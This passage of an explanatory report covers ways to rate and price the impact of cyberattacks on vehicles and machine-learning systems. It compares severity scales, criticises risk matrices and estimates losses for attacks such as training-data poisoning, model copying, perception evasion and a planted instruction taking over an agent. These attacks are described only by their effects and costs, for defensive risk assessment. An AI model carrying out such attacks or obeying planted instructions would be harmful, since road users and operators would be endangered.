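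| 4 | Level 3 in several vehicles | Level 3 in several vehicles |

Abouelnaga and Jakobs rated the false speed limits on this scale. They expect light or moderate injuries in several vehicles and rate the safety impact at 2, whereas it would be 1 for a single car. The step is crude, since two cars and two thousand get the same increase, but it separates one death from many.

Jayaratne and colleagues, from Coventry and Swansea universities and the Singapore research agency A*STAR, measure the wider harm with a traffic simulator. They compare runs of each scenario with and without the attack. None of their attacks targets a trained model. But the simulator needs only the effect of an attack as input, such as a sudden stop, so it could also simulate a car that brakes because its perception model falsely detects an obstacle.

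In the simplest of the three scenarios, an attacker makes a car brake hard on a busy 70 mph motorway, and six cars behind it crash into one another. The last column below applies the study's own thresholds to its figures.

| Car | Change in speed | Chance of death | Published rating | Rating by the study's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked car | 92 km/h | 66% | Severe | Severe |
| 1st behind | 92 km/h | 48% | Severe | Severe |
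| 2nd | 79 km/h | 21% | Major | Severe |
| 3rd | 74 km/h | 14% | Major | Severe |
| 4th | 64 km/h | 6% | Major | Major |
| 5th | 60 km/h | 4% | Major | Major |
| 6th | 51 km/h | 2% | Moderate | Major |

The study counts two cars with severe impacts, four with major impacts and one with a moderate impact. By its own thresholds, the counts should be four severe and three major. Either set of counts is more informative than a single rating of "severe" for the whole outcome. With one person in each car, the probabilities of death add up to 1.6 expected deaths, 59% of which occur outside the attacked car.

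These figures seem too high. The attacked car has stopped when the next one hits it at 92 km/h, and the study gives both cars a change in speed of 92 km/h. Its own formula divides the 92 km/h between them, so cars of equal weight would each change speed by 46 km/h. That makes the impact moderate for both, and the chance of death falls to about 1% in the car behind and 0.3% in the attacked car. If every car hits one stationary car of its own weight, the expected deaths drop from 1.6 to about 0.03. The real figure could be higher, because a car that runs into several jammed together loses more than half its speed. Even after the correction, about nine-tenths of the risk falls on the other cars, so there is still reason to look beyond the attacked car.

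In another scenario, cars are disabled on a four-lane stretch of the M25, London's orbital motorway, during an afternoon peak hour with 7,167 vehicles. The study rates the loss of speed and of traffic flow as negligible down to 75% of normal, moderate down to 50%, major down to 25%, and severe below that. The results cover the 3 km before the blockage.

| Lanes blocked | Speed, share of normal | Flow, share of normal |
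|---|---|---|
| One | 97% (negligible) | 100% (negligible) |
| Two | 67% (moderate) | 94% (negligible) |
| Three | 44% (major) | 59% (moderate) |

If an analyst rates only the vehicle, the operational impact is severe whether the attacker stops one car or three, because each disabled car has lost a core function. With one lane blocked, the driver is stranded but motorway traffic is barely affected. With three blocked, roughly 2,900 fewer vehicles get through in the hour, and the vehicle rating leaves all of them out. The analyst needs both ratings, because a network rating alone would hide the stranded driver.

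In the remaining scenario, the attacker takes over a roadside transmitter and sends connected cars false speed limits that drop in steps from 50 mph to 30 mph, followed by a false lane closure. The study assumes that every connected car obeys and that human drivers ignore the messages. When 60% of cars are connected, speed falls to 58% of normal over the 1 km within the transmitter's range, which is rated a moderate impact. If the assessed area also includes the 2 km of road before it, speed is 79% of normal and the impact is rated negligible.

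The longer stretch gets the lower rating, even though it contains all the delay on the shorter one and more, because the study averages speed over the area. An analyst could therefore lower the rating of almost any disruption by choosing a larger area. Total hours of delay, which the study lists as an optional measure, cannot fall when the area grows to include more delayed traffic.

Jayaratne and colleagues describe their bands as a template to adjust, and rating a 25% drop in every vehicle's speed as negligible is lenient. They matched their modelled normal traffic on the M25 to recorded data, but had almost no data from real attacks to check the modelled disruption against.

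### What other scales grade

Scales from outside the car industry rate other things, and several use the same words for different harms. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) has five levels, from very low to very high, and covers harm to an organisation's operations and assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. It rates loss of life as high, and several effects of that severity together as very high.

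The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices in use rates harm to patients by severity. An injury is minor if it needs no professional care and serious if it does. Permanent impairment is critical, and death is catastrophic.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws, mostly grades technical effect. Its base score from 0 to 10 reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and what an attacker could then do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. Version 4, released in 2023, added two ways to record safety effects. A supplementary metric records danger to people as "negligible" or "present" but doesn't change the score. An organisation that adjusts the score to its own setting can also mark an effect on other systems as a safety matter, which can raise the score. The threshold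 for both is major injury to at least one person.

The table shows how the scales would treat three harms.

| Scale | A cut that needs stitches | One death | Ten deaths in several vehicles or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Moderate | Severe | Severe |
| EVITA | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| NIST SP 800-30 | Low | High | Very high |
| FDA guidance | Serious | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| CVSS 4 safety metric | Negligible | Present | Present |

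Copying a rating from one scale to another by matching the words is therefore unsafe. A supplier of medical sensors might call the cut "serious", and a carmaker might read that as "major", one level too high.

Some scales grade the burden on the organisation. In an example scale from Unger and colleagues, the organisation can absorb a negligible impact without management effort, while a severe one could lead to the collapse of the business. On that scale, a pedestrian's death that places little burden on the operator could be rated below a long billing failure.

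The scores made for machine learning tend to measure technical effect. Bitton and colleagues base their severity scores on security experts' comparisons of the attributes of attacks on trained models. *FRAME* (2025), an automated framework for the same kind of attack, takes more account of the setting. It combines the deployment environment, the characteristics of each attack technique and results from earlier experiments, mainly to identify which attacks realistically threaten a particular system.

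The AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software security group OWASP has been drafting since 2025, rates flaws in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for traits that make a flaw more dangerous, such as the agent's autonomy, memory and access to tools. An agent that books meeting rooms and one that sets the dose on a hospital pump could share all of these traits, so their technical scores may be close if the same planted instruction takes over both. The analyst still has to write a damage scenario for each to record that only the pump agent can kill a patient.

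## Combining ratings of safety, money, operation and privacy

An analyst who follows ISO/SAE 21434 gives each damage scenario four impact ratings: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The operator has one budget, so someone must decide whether a scenario with a severe safety rating takes priority over one with a severe financial rating. The analyst can take the highest of the four ratings, keep a separate result for each category, add up weighted points, or take a weighted average.

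Two hypothetical attacks on a small firm that hires out driverless cars show how much the choice of how to combine the ratings matters. In one, a printed pattern hides a pedestrian from a car's perception model, and the car hits and kills the pedestrian. The car can still drive, and insurance covers the costs. In the other, an attacker breaks into the firm's update server and installs a sabotaged model that rejects every camera image. No car can leave the depot and nobody is hurt, but the firm goes bankrupt. The attacker also copies the customers' names and addresses.

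| | Pedestrian killed | Fleet disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Severe | Negligible |
| Financial | Negligible | Severe |
| Operational (can the cars still run?) | Negligible | Severe |
| Privacy | Negligible | Major |

Assume that both attacks have medium feasibility.

### Taking the highest rating

Each attack has at least one severe rating, so both count as severe. The standard's example matrix gives both a risk value of 4, and the firm still doesn't know which to tackle first. The rule uses only the highest rating, so the fleet attack would get the same result if it had harmed nobody's privacy.

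ISO/SAE 21434 does not require this rule. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) reports that one draft of the standard required a single impact rating for use in a matrix, but a later draft made matrices optional and set no requirements for how to rate impact. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting) notes that, under the standard, analysts determine a risk for each category and may focus on the most critical one. This leaves each company to decide how a level in one category compares with the same level in another.

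One threat, such as a sabotaged update, can lead to several damage scenarios. Lautenbach and colleagues recommend using the highest impact among those scenarios so as not to underestimate the threat. This is not an argument for taking the highest rating across categories.

### Keeping a separate result for each category

The EVITA project rated safety, financial, operational and privacy harm separately. *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios* (Ruddle, Ward and colleagues, 2009) describes its severity rating as a vector with these four components, each with its own risk level from R0 upwards. For financial, operational and privacy harm, the risk level depends on the severity (0 to 4) and on how likely an attack is to succeed (1 to 5). For safety, it also depends on controllability, which rates whether a driver could avoid the accident, from C1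 (usually) to C4 (never). Each step from C1 towards C4 usually raises the risk level by one.

The firm's two attacks both have medium feasibility, so their attack probability is 3. The pedestrian's death has a safety severity of 3, and controllability is C4 because nobody is driving, which gives a risk level of R6. The fleet attack affects many vehicles, so its financial and operational severities are both 4 and its privacy severity is 3. These give R4 for the financial and operational risks and R3 for privacy. The pedestrian's death ranks highest, and no financial loss could outrank it at this attack probability, because financial severity stops at 4, which gives only R4.

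The result depends heavily on which category a harm goes into. EVITA's analysts gave an attack on automatic braking a safety severity of 0, because they assumed that drivers would brake for themselves. They gave it an operational severity of 2 for the damage to the function's reputation, and rated the easiest version of the attack R4, "a moderate commercial risk". If the same attack stopped a driverless car from braking and could kill one person, its risk would be R7+, which Ruddle and colleagues consider unlikely to be acceptable. The analysts also classed attacks on automatic emergency calls as operational harm, although they recognised that a failed call could leave casualties worse off.

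### Adding points

HEAVENS was a Swedish project that ran from 2013 to 2016. Its partners included Volvo Technology, Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, according to its final report, Olsson (2016), *HEAling Vulnerabilities to ENhance Software Security and Safety*. Islam and colleagues (2016), in *A Risk Assessment Framework for Automotive Embedded Systems*, set out its scoring. Each category gets 0 points for no impact, 1 for low, 10 for medium and 100 for high. Safety and financial points then count ten times:

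total = 10 × (safety + financial) + operational + privacy and legislative.

A total of 1 to 19 is low, 20 to 99 medium, 100 to 999 high, and 1,000 or more critical. The pedestrian's death scores 10 × 100 = 1,000. The fleet attack scores 10 × 100 + 100 + 10 = 1,110. Both are critical, but the fleet attack comes first if the firm ranks by points. Operational and privacy harm alone cannot be critical, because their scores add up to at most 200.

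Röttgermann and colleagues report that companies commonly use HEAVENS for analyses under ISO/SAE 21434. They warn that using it does not by itself show that a company meets the standard, because HEAVENS merges the impact categories and its financial rating concerns the organisation rather than the road user.

Checking a HEAVENS score also means checking how the software stores the weights. Ansys' *Risk Graph*, a manual page for a commercial tool, lists the safety points as 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, which already include the factor of ten. An analyst who applied the factor again would give a death 10,000 points.

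### Taking a weighted average

Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2025), in *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, rate impact as a weighted average of the levels in five categories: safety, financial, informational, operational and staging. Staging means how far the attack opens the way to further attacks. They use this rating to adjust the estimated effect of countermeasures during an incident.

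Suppose the levels run from 0 for negligible to 3 for severe, and all weights are equal. The fleet attack also gets a 2 for staging, because control of the update server would allow other attacks. The pedestrian's death averages 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the fleet attack averages (0 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 5 = 2.0. For the death to rank first, safety would need more than 3.3 times the weight of each of the other categories. This break-even weight depends on how the analyst numbers the ordinal scale. If the levels were numbered 0, 1, 10 and 100, as in HEAVENS, just over 2.2 times the weight would be enough.

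An average also falls when the analyst adds a category in which there is no harm. This can happen in Lautenbach and colleagues' update of HEAVENS, which divides the points by the highest possible total so that companies can add categories without changing the boundaries between levels. A result of 0.45 or more is severe, and a result from 0.05 up to 0.45 is major. With the four original categories and weights, a death with no other harm scores 1,000 ÷ 2,200 = 0.455, which is severe. But their worked example, about a truck's speed limiter, has a fifth category for the fleet owner's losses, and the highest possible total is 2,300. The same death would score 0.435 on that scale, which is only major.

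If the crash also left the vehicle unable to drive, the score would be 1,100 ÷ 2,300 = 0.478, and the rating would go back to severe. The rating of a pedestrian's death would depend on whether the car still runs. The attack in the worked example is also rated major, with a score of 0.091. In the worst case, it leaves someone with light injuries, puts the truck out of action and costs the fleet owner a substantial but bearable sum.

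The four methods put the firm's two attacks in different orders:

| Method | Pedestrian killed | Fleet disabled | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | Severe | Severe | Neither |
| Separate results (EVITA) | Safety R6 | Financial R4, operational R4, privacy R3 | Pedestrian killed |
| Weighted points (HEAVENS) | 1,000 | 1,110 | Fleet disabled, though both are critical |
| Average with equal weights | 0.6 | 2.0 | Fleet disabled |

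### Hidden exchange rates

Every method above contains a trade-off weight between injuries and money, even if nobody chose it. An analyst can find this weight by looking for injuries and financial losses that get the same score.

If the analyst uses the highest of the four ratings, a severe injury and a severe financial loss go into the same column of the matrix. Suppose a company defines a severe loss as anything over €50,000. A death and a loss of €51,000 then get the same impact rating. If the attack that causes the loss is slightly easier, the loss gets a risk value of 4 and the death a 3. Even good reasons for each definition would not justify treating the two harms as equal.

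HEAVENS gives 1,000 points both to a death and to a loss that threatens an organisation's existence. Islam and colleagues explain that safety and financial impacts have the worst consequences, since people may die and organisations may go bankrupt. This is a reason to weight both above operational and privacy harm, but it doesn't show that a death and a bankruptcy are equally bad. They also note that €10,000 may threaten a small enterprise's existence, while €100,000 may be trivial for a large one. The same death could therefore count as much as €10,000 in one company's model and billions in another's. A vehicle that won't run scores 100 points, the same as a life-threatening injury that the victim will probably survive.

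EVITA reports the four categories separately, but its results also imply exchange rates between them, because all four use the same risk levels and analysts deal with the highest levels first. For a given attack probability, a fatal accident with controllability C1 gets the same risk level as a loss of about €1,000. Drivers can usually avoid such an accident, so the implied value of a death is higher than that. If they avoid it 99 times out of 100, the value is €1,000 ÷ 0.01 = €100,000. At C4, the same accident gets a risk level three steps higher, so the exchange rate also depends on how much control the driver has.

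Averaging the ratings with equal weights gives perhaps the strangest trade-off between types of harm. A death scores 3 points, the same as an attack that causes a moderate financial loss, partly degrades a function and leaks some mildly sensitive data.

Analysts rarely write these equations down, but an operator can judge them more easily than a table of weights. A manager who approved "safety counts ten times" might well object to "a death counts the same as losing €10,000". Analysts can instead choose explicit trade-off weights from the start.

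### What Cox proved about matrices

Matrices cause a further problem even when every loss is in euros and no ratings need combining. Suppose a matrix has frequency bands of 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1 attacks a year, and a single band for losses between €1 million and €100 million.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Loss per attack | €90 million | €1.1 million |
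| Frequency band | 0.01–0.1 | 0.1–1 |
| Loss band | €1m–€100m | €1m–€100m |
| Expected annual loss | €8.1 million | €121,000 |

B ranks higher than A because both losses are in the same band and B is in the higher frequency band, even though A's expected annual loss is 67 times as large. Expected annual loss can range from €10,000 to €10 million in A's cell and from €100,000 to €100 million in B's, so the two ranges overlap widely. Splitting the loss band at €10 million would help only a little, because A would move up one loss band and a matrix that treats frequency and loss alike would then rank the two scenarios as equal.

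Such a pair exists wherever two cells with different ratings share a side. Risks just either side of the line have almost the same frequency, but their losses can be far apart. The pair only needs a large loss on the lower-rated side and a small one on the other.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) requires only that every risk with the top rating be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. Cox proves that a matrix can meet this requirement only if no top-rated cell shares a side with a bottom-rated one. In the example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434, the top rating, 5, is well away from the bottom rating, 1, but for easy attacks a 1 is next to a 3. If a company assigned frequencies and euro amounts to the levels, some risks rated 1 would be larger than some rated 3.

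Cox also finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Many of the other pairs get the same rating even though one risk is much larger. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), this part of Cox's argument assumes that probability and impact are independent and evenly spread over their ranges.

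The errors get worse if more frequent attacks tend to do less harm. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 1, and rates a risk as low if both are below 0.5 and medium if just one is above 0.5. If likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75, a risk with values of 0.40 and 0.35 is rated low and has a product of 0.14, while one with values of 0.65 and 0.10 is rated medium and has a product of only 0.065. The matrix ranks every pair of a low and a medium risk in the wrong order, because the products of the low risks are all above 0.125 and those of the medium risks are all below it. This is worse than ranking each pair at random, which would be right half the time.

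Cox suggests, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, that this pattern may be common in practice. It could plausibly apply to driverless cars. Stickers on road signs may be a frequent nuisance that rarely hurts anyone, while an attack through the update server would be rare but could disable or crash a whole fleet.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel later reviewed 30 papers on the use of risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), they conclude that matrices produce arbitrary rankings and that better design cannot fix this. For example, the ranking can change with the arbitrary choice of whether high or low numbers are worse. Suppose an analyst rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and multiplies the two ratings. A very rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and a middling risk scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the middling risk ranks first. If 1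 is the worst instead, the catastrophe scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the middling risk still scores 9, but the catastrophe now ranks first because lower scores are worse.

*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that choosing protections by working down a priority list, even a correctly ranked one, can give poor results when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Suppose thieves will use one of two techniques next year, each with a 50% chance. Measures P and Q would each save €100,000 if the thieves use the first technique, and measure R would save €90,000 if they use the second. On average, P and Q save €50,000 each and R saves €45,000, so a firm that can afford two measures and follows the list buys P and Q. It then saves either €200,000 or nothing. If it bought P and R instead, it would save either €100,000 or €90,000. A cautious firm might prefer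 that, even though the average saving is €5,000 lower.

### When a matrix is good enough

Practitioners defend matrices because they are quick, give people a shared language and work with little data. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that they have many limitations but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. Talbot also warns that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings with them.

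A risk matrix is quick to use, which helps when there are many threats to assess. Lautenbach and colleagues report that the number of combinations of asset and threat was one of the main difficulties with HEAVENS. They propose a quick first pass that rates attacks needing physical access as low feasibility and remote attacks as high. On their matrix, every scenario with a major or severe impact then gets a risk value of at least 3, and they regard only values of 1 and 2 as acceptable in most cases. The first pass therefore sets aside only scenarios with a lower impact, and the analyst can spend the time saved on the rest. This use of a matrix is sound as long as the impact ratings are right, because the order of the remaining scenarios doesn't matter yet.

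A shared language helps only if people use the words the same way, which they are more likely to do for injuries than for financial losses. The argument from scarce data is weaker. To put scenario A in the band from 0.01 to 0.1, someone must already have a rough idea of its frequency, and most of that information is then lost in the matrix. Rough figures are often enough. Even if all four estimates for A and B were wrong by a factor of two, with A's too high and B's too low, A's expected annual loss would still be about €2 million and B's €484,000.

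Matrices also work better when likelihood and impact tend to rise together, and Cox agrees that they can be very useful in that case. An analyst can check this by plotting rough estimates of both for a few dozen scenarios. If the points slope downwards, or if the same money could go to either of two scenarios, the analyst should compare the estimates instead of the ratings.

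## Putting a price on the operator's own losses

To calculate an expected annual loss, an analyst has to replace ratings such as "major" with amounts of money. The operator's own losses are the natural place to start, because many of them appear in its accounts. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) gives the analyst a list of loss categories to estimate.

### How FAIR builds up a loss

FAIR multiplies how often a loss happens by how much it costs, and breaks down both numbers. The Center for Internet Security's guide, *FAIR*, explains that the frequency depends on the number of attempts and the percentage that succeed. FAIR calls this percentage "vulnerability", although security specialists usually use the word for a flaw in a system.

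The cost has a primary and a secondary part. Primary loss follows directly from the event, such as a day on which a freight yard cannot work. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as a customer's lawsuit or a regulator's fine. These reactions do not always follow, so secondary loss has a probability of its own:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × (primary loss + chance of a reaction × secondary loss).

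O'Reilly's *FAIR Terminology*, a chapter of the method's handbook, lists six forms of loss: productivity, response, replacement, competitive advantage, fines and judgments, and reputation. CIS counts the first three as primary and the rest as secondary, which is a sensible default with some exceptions. For example, the cost of defending a lawsuit is a response cost, but it is secondary because it arises only if somebody sues.

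The Open Group, the industry body that publishes FAIR as a standard, describes it as applicable to any risk scenario. But *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) points out that FAIR does not prescribe a complete procedure for collecting an organisation's data or choosing probability distributions. Two analysts who both follow FAIR can therefore get very different totals.

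This example returns to the freight company whose trained model reads container codes, with new invented figures. A contractor who labels training images secretly adds false labels. After the next round of training, the model sends some containers to the wrong bay. Staff notice after 60 days and take the model offline for 10 days to repair it.

### Wrong decisions and downtime

Unlike an ordinary outage, a poisoned model costs money while the system appears to work, so the analyst has to estimate how many wrong decisions it makes before anyone notices. The yard handles 400 containers a day. The clean model misdirected 0.5% of them and the poisoned one misdirects 1.5%, so the attack causes four extra errors a day, or 240 if it goes unnoticed for 60 days. If each error costs €250 in extra haulage and staff time, the loss is €60,000.

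An average cost per error works only if the errors are a representative sample of all decisions. An attacker who chooses which containers go astray could pick the ones full of medicines or electronics. The error rate would barely change, but €250 per error would be far too low.

Once the model is offline, staff read the codes by hand and manage only 60% of the usual work, leaving 160 containers a day unhandled. Each would have brought in €120, but the company saves €70 in fuel and haulage, so it loses €50. Customers send half of these containers later. The company therefore loses 80 × €50 = €4,000 a day, plus €1,500 a day in overtime, or €55,000 over the ten days.

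Counting the full revenue from all 160 containers (€192,000) would be a mistake, and so would adding the wages of idle staff. The company pays those wages whether or not the containers move, so the €50 already includes them.

The 60% figure deserves the most scrutiny because it depends on how well people can work without the model. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a large retailer that used AI for forecasting, stock and warehouse work. When a cyber-related outage hit the platform that ran these systems, the distribution centres had to switch to paper. Staff picked the wrong products and deliveries ran late. Michael Daum, who leads the AI claims centre at the insurer Allianz Commercial, says that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. The freight company could test its own figure by running the yard by hand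 for a morning.

### Retraining after poisoning

To repair the model, the company has to find the false labels, retrain the model and test it. For a small vision model, computing time may be the cheapest part. Suppose the company kept a copy of its training data from before the contractor arrived and has added 40,000 images since. Checking those images at €0.50 each costs €20,000, training costs €3,000 and testing costs €12,000, which totals €35,000.

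Without the old copy, the company would have to check all 400,000 of its images, and the total would rise to €215,000. The copy is therefore worth €180,000 in this scenario. For a large language model the proportions can be quite different, because a single training run may cost millions.

The analyst can likewise value destroyed data by the cost of collecting it again. Some data, such as images from an unusually snowy winter, cannot be collected again. The loss is then the model's poorer performance until the company has gathered something equivalent. If data is leaked, the company still has it, so the costs are those of notifying customers, paying fines and losing whatever advantage the company had from being the only one with the data.

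### What a copied model is worth

Suppose the freight company also lets other yards use its model online for a fee, and a rival uses the service to copy the model, which cost €400,000 to build. The company still has a working model and does not need to rebuild it, so the €400,000 does not measure its loss. That amount is closer to a ceiling on what the rival saved.

The company's loss is the profit it would have earned if the rival had needed to build its own model. Say the fees bring in €300,000 of profit a year, the rival would have needed 18 months, and it now takes 40% of the business straight away. The loss is

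0.4 × €300,000 × 1.5 = €180,000.

If the rival would have needed five years and now takes 80% of the business, the loss is €1.2 million, three times the cost of building the model. If the thief has no use for the model, the loss may be close to zero. The loss can therefore be higher or lower than the cost to rebuild, which is the right figure only when the owner has to rebuild, for instance because ransomware has destroyed every copy.

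If the thief could also practise evasion attacks on the stolen copy, the analyst should raise the frequency of successful evasion attacks in the risk model. Also including the cost of those attacks in the loss from the theft would count it twice.

### Fines, claims and reputation

Past fines are a poor guide to the next one. *RCVaR* (Franco, Künzler and colleagues, 2023) reports 837 fines under the EU's privacy law between July 2018 and November 2021, totalling €1.2 billion. The average is €1.4 million, but two fines, against Amazon (€746 million) and WhatsApp (€225 million), make up about four-fifths of the total. The rest average roughly €0.3 million. A small freight company should base its estimate on fines against firms of its own size for similar failings. The operator's own losses also include court awards after a death.

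To price damage to reputation, the analyst estimates who would act differently and what that would cost. In the poisoning case, suppose there is a 50% chance that customers claim €60,000 for late deliveries, and a 25% chance that a customer worth €80,000 in future profit leaves. The expected losses are €30,000 and €20,000.

| Form of loss | Training data poisoned | Model copied |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | €115,000 | 0 |
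| Response (investigation, legal advice) | €40,000 | €25,000 |
| Replacement | €35,000 | 0 |
| Competitive advantage | 0 | €180,000 |
| Fines and judgments | €30,000 | 0 |
| Reputation | €20,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **€240,000** | **€205,000** |

Almost half of the poisoning loss comes from lost productivity, and a quarter comes from decisions the model made before anyone suspected it. A list of losses based on ordinary data breaches could easily leave those out.

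### From an expert's range to an expected loss

The totals above describe one course of events. Staff may notice the poisoning after a week or after a year, so the analyst needs a range of losses and a probability for each part of that range. Analysts commonly ask an expert for a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the loss is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high figure.

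Suppose the expert answers €50,000 and €5 million. The analyst might fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell curve. Its losses are never negative, and it allows for a few very large ones, which suits Franco and colleagues' observation that cyber costs usually have a heavy tail. The median is the point that is the same multiple away from both ends:

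median = √(€50,000 × €5,000,000) = €500,000.

The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The ends of a 90% interval lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, so

σ = ln(5,000,000 ÷ 50,000) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 1.40,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = €500,000 × 2.66 = €1.33 million.

If such events happen 0.2 times a year on average, the expected annual loss is 0.2 × €1.33 million, or about €266,000. About 82% of years have no loss.

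The mean is far above the median because the range extends by equal multiples, not equal amounts in euros, on either side of the median. A loss ten times the median is €4.5 million above it, while a loss one-tenth of the median is only €450,000 below it. Large losses therefore raise the mean much more than small ones lower it, and only about a quarter of losses exceed the mean.

Using the median by mistake would give an expected annual loss of €100,000. Suppose a defence costs €80,000 a year and halves the frequency of attacks. It would then appear to save only €50,000 a year, so the operator would turn it down, although it would save €133,000 a year on average.

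Losses above €5 million make up one event in 20, but they average €10.7 million and contribute 40% of the mean loss. The expert said only how rare these losses are. Their size comes from the analyst's choice of a lognormal curve, so other curves are worth testing.

| How the analyst uses €50,000 and €5 million | Mean loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 90% interval | €1.33 million | €266,000 |
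| Lognormal, 80% interval | €2.51 million | €502,000 |
| Lognormal, 90% interval, losses capped at €5 million | €1.04 million | €209,000 |
| PERT, minimum and maximum, with €500,000 most likely | €1.18 million | €235,000 |

The second row matters because people often give ranges that are too narrow. If the expert's 90% interval contains only 80% of losses, the expected annual loss almost doubles. Disagreement among experts is a separate problem.

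The cap in the third row suits a firm with assets of €5 million, because the firm cannot lose more than it has. Its creditors and anyone it has harmed bear any losses beyond that, so a model of everyone's losses should not include the cap.

PERT is a curve that analysts fit to a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its mean is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6. The result here is close to the lognormal one, but PERT rules out any loss above €5 million. An operator deciding how much insurance to buy would therefore reach quite different answers with the two curves. When The Open Group revised its risk analysis standard, it dropped a separate setting for the expert's confidence in the most likely value and left this to the choice of distribution, so analysts need to give a written reason for that choice.

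Heavy-tailed losses also take more simulation to estimate accurately. In this example, an estimate of the annual loss from 1,000 simulated years is typically off by about €50,000, nearly a fifth of the true figure. With 100,000 years, the typical error falls to about €5,000.

### Two published estimates for attacks on trained models

*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo simulation to turn the likelihood of an attack and a range of impacts into a distribution of losses. For a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system, it estimates an expected annual loss of about $1.6 million, with a heavy tail of much larger losses. The paper also applies the method to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

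The abstract does not name a source for the impact ranges. Anyone reusing the $1.6 million figure needs to know that source, because any error in the ranges carries through the simulation to the result. Conventional loss records are most useful for ransomware, since much of the harm comes from locked files and stopped work, as it would in any other system. Applying the method to evasion and poisoning shows that it can handle those attacks, but showing that its estimates are accurate would require records of what such attacks have cost.

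Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, gives every input for an example in which cybercriminals poison the data behind a selection system so that it favours men over women.

| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attackers' capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Strength of the defences | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Productivity loss per event | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
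| Chance of a fine or judgment | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of the fine or judgment | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

In FAIR, an attempt succeeds when the attackers' capability exceeds the strength of the defences. With these inputs, fewer than one attempt in 100 fails. Enríquez simulates 1,000 years and gets an expected annual loss of $55,884. Calculating by hand with the PERT formula gives nearly the same result, $55,972, from 5.17 events a year that each cost $4,167 plus 80% of $8,333.

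The arithmetic is sound, but Enríquez gives no source for the dollar amounts. Another example in the paper lists ten invented costs of data poisoning, ranging from 52,000 to 318,000 and averaging 169,300. If those figures are in dollars, using their average instead of roughly $11,000 per event would raise the expected annual loss to about $870,000.

Losses exceed the "AI value at risk" in the title, $81,589, in about 14% of the simulated years, although Enríquez presents it as the worst annual loss at 95% confidence. Enríquez finds the simulated results unstable at both ends, discards the lowest and highest 10%, and takes the 95th percentile of what remains. The 95th percentile of the middle 80% is only the 86th percentile of all the simulated years. Even the ordinary 90th percentile is higher, at $87,879. An operator that held $81,589 in reserve to cover 19 years in 20 would run short about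 one year in seven.

Enríquez estimates harm to people's rights from the fines that regulators are likely to impose, because the harm itself is hard to measure. This is reasonable for the operator's own accounts, but as in the hire-car collision, a fine does not measure the harm to the victim.

### What breach surveys measure

Some loss figures come from surveys in which organisations report what their incidents cost. Franco and colleagues built their cost model from published industry reports because expert estimates are expensive and reflect each expert's experience. One survey they cite put the average cost of a data breach in 2020 at $1.09 million for multinational companies and $101,000 for small and medium-sized ones. Because the first figure is about 11 times the second, an analyst should not apply a single average to every operator.

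The model starts from a company's market value, converts it into a cost and adjusts that cost for up to 11 features of the business. It multiplies the adjustments together, which is correct only if they are independent. If firms that detect attacks quickly also tend to keep their software up to date, the two discounts partly reflect the same good management, so the estimate will be too low. The model also raises costs by 9.6% a year to update figures from old reports, which alone doubles the estimate over eight years.

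Survey averages also don't show how losses are distributed. Franco and colleagues cite an average cost of $761,106 to recover from a ransomware attack in 2021. If losses are lognormal with a σ of 1.4, as in the expert's example, that average implies a median of about $286,000, and one loss in 100 exceeds $7.4 million. The same average is consistent with a σ of 2, in which case the median is only $103,000 and one loss in 100 exceeds $10.8 million.

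A distribution of recorded losses is more useful for a risk model. The Cyentia Institute's IRIS studies, including the 2025 edition, provide one for publicly known incidents, and an analyst can fit a curve to its median and a high percentile. But incidents often become public because the law requires disclosure or because they are too big to hide. The data are therefore likely to omit small losses and undetected ones, such as those caused by a poisoned model.

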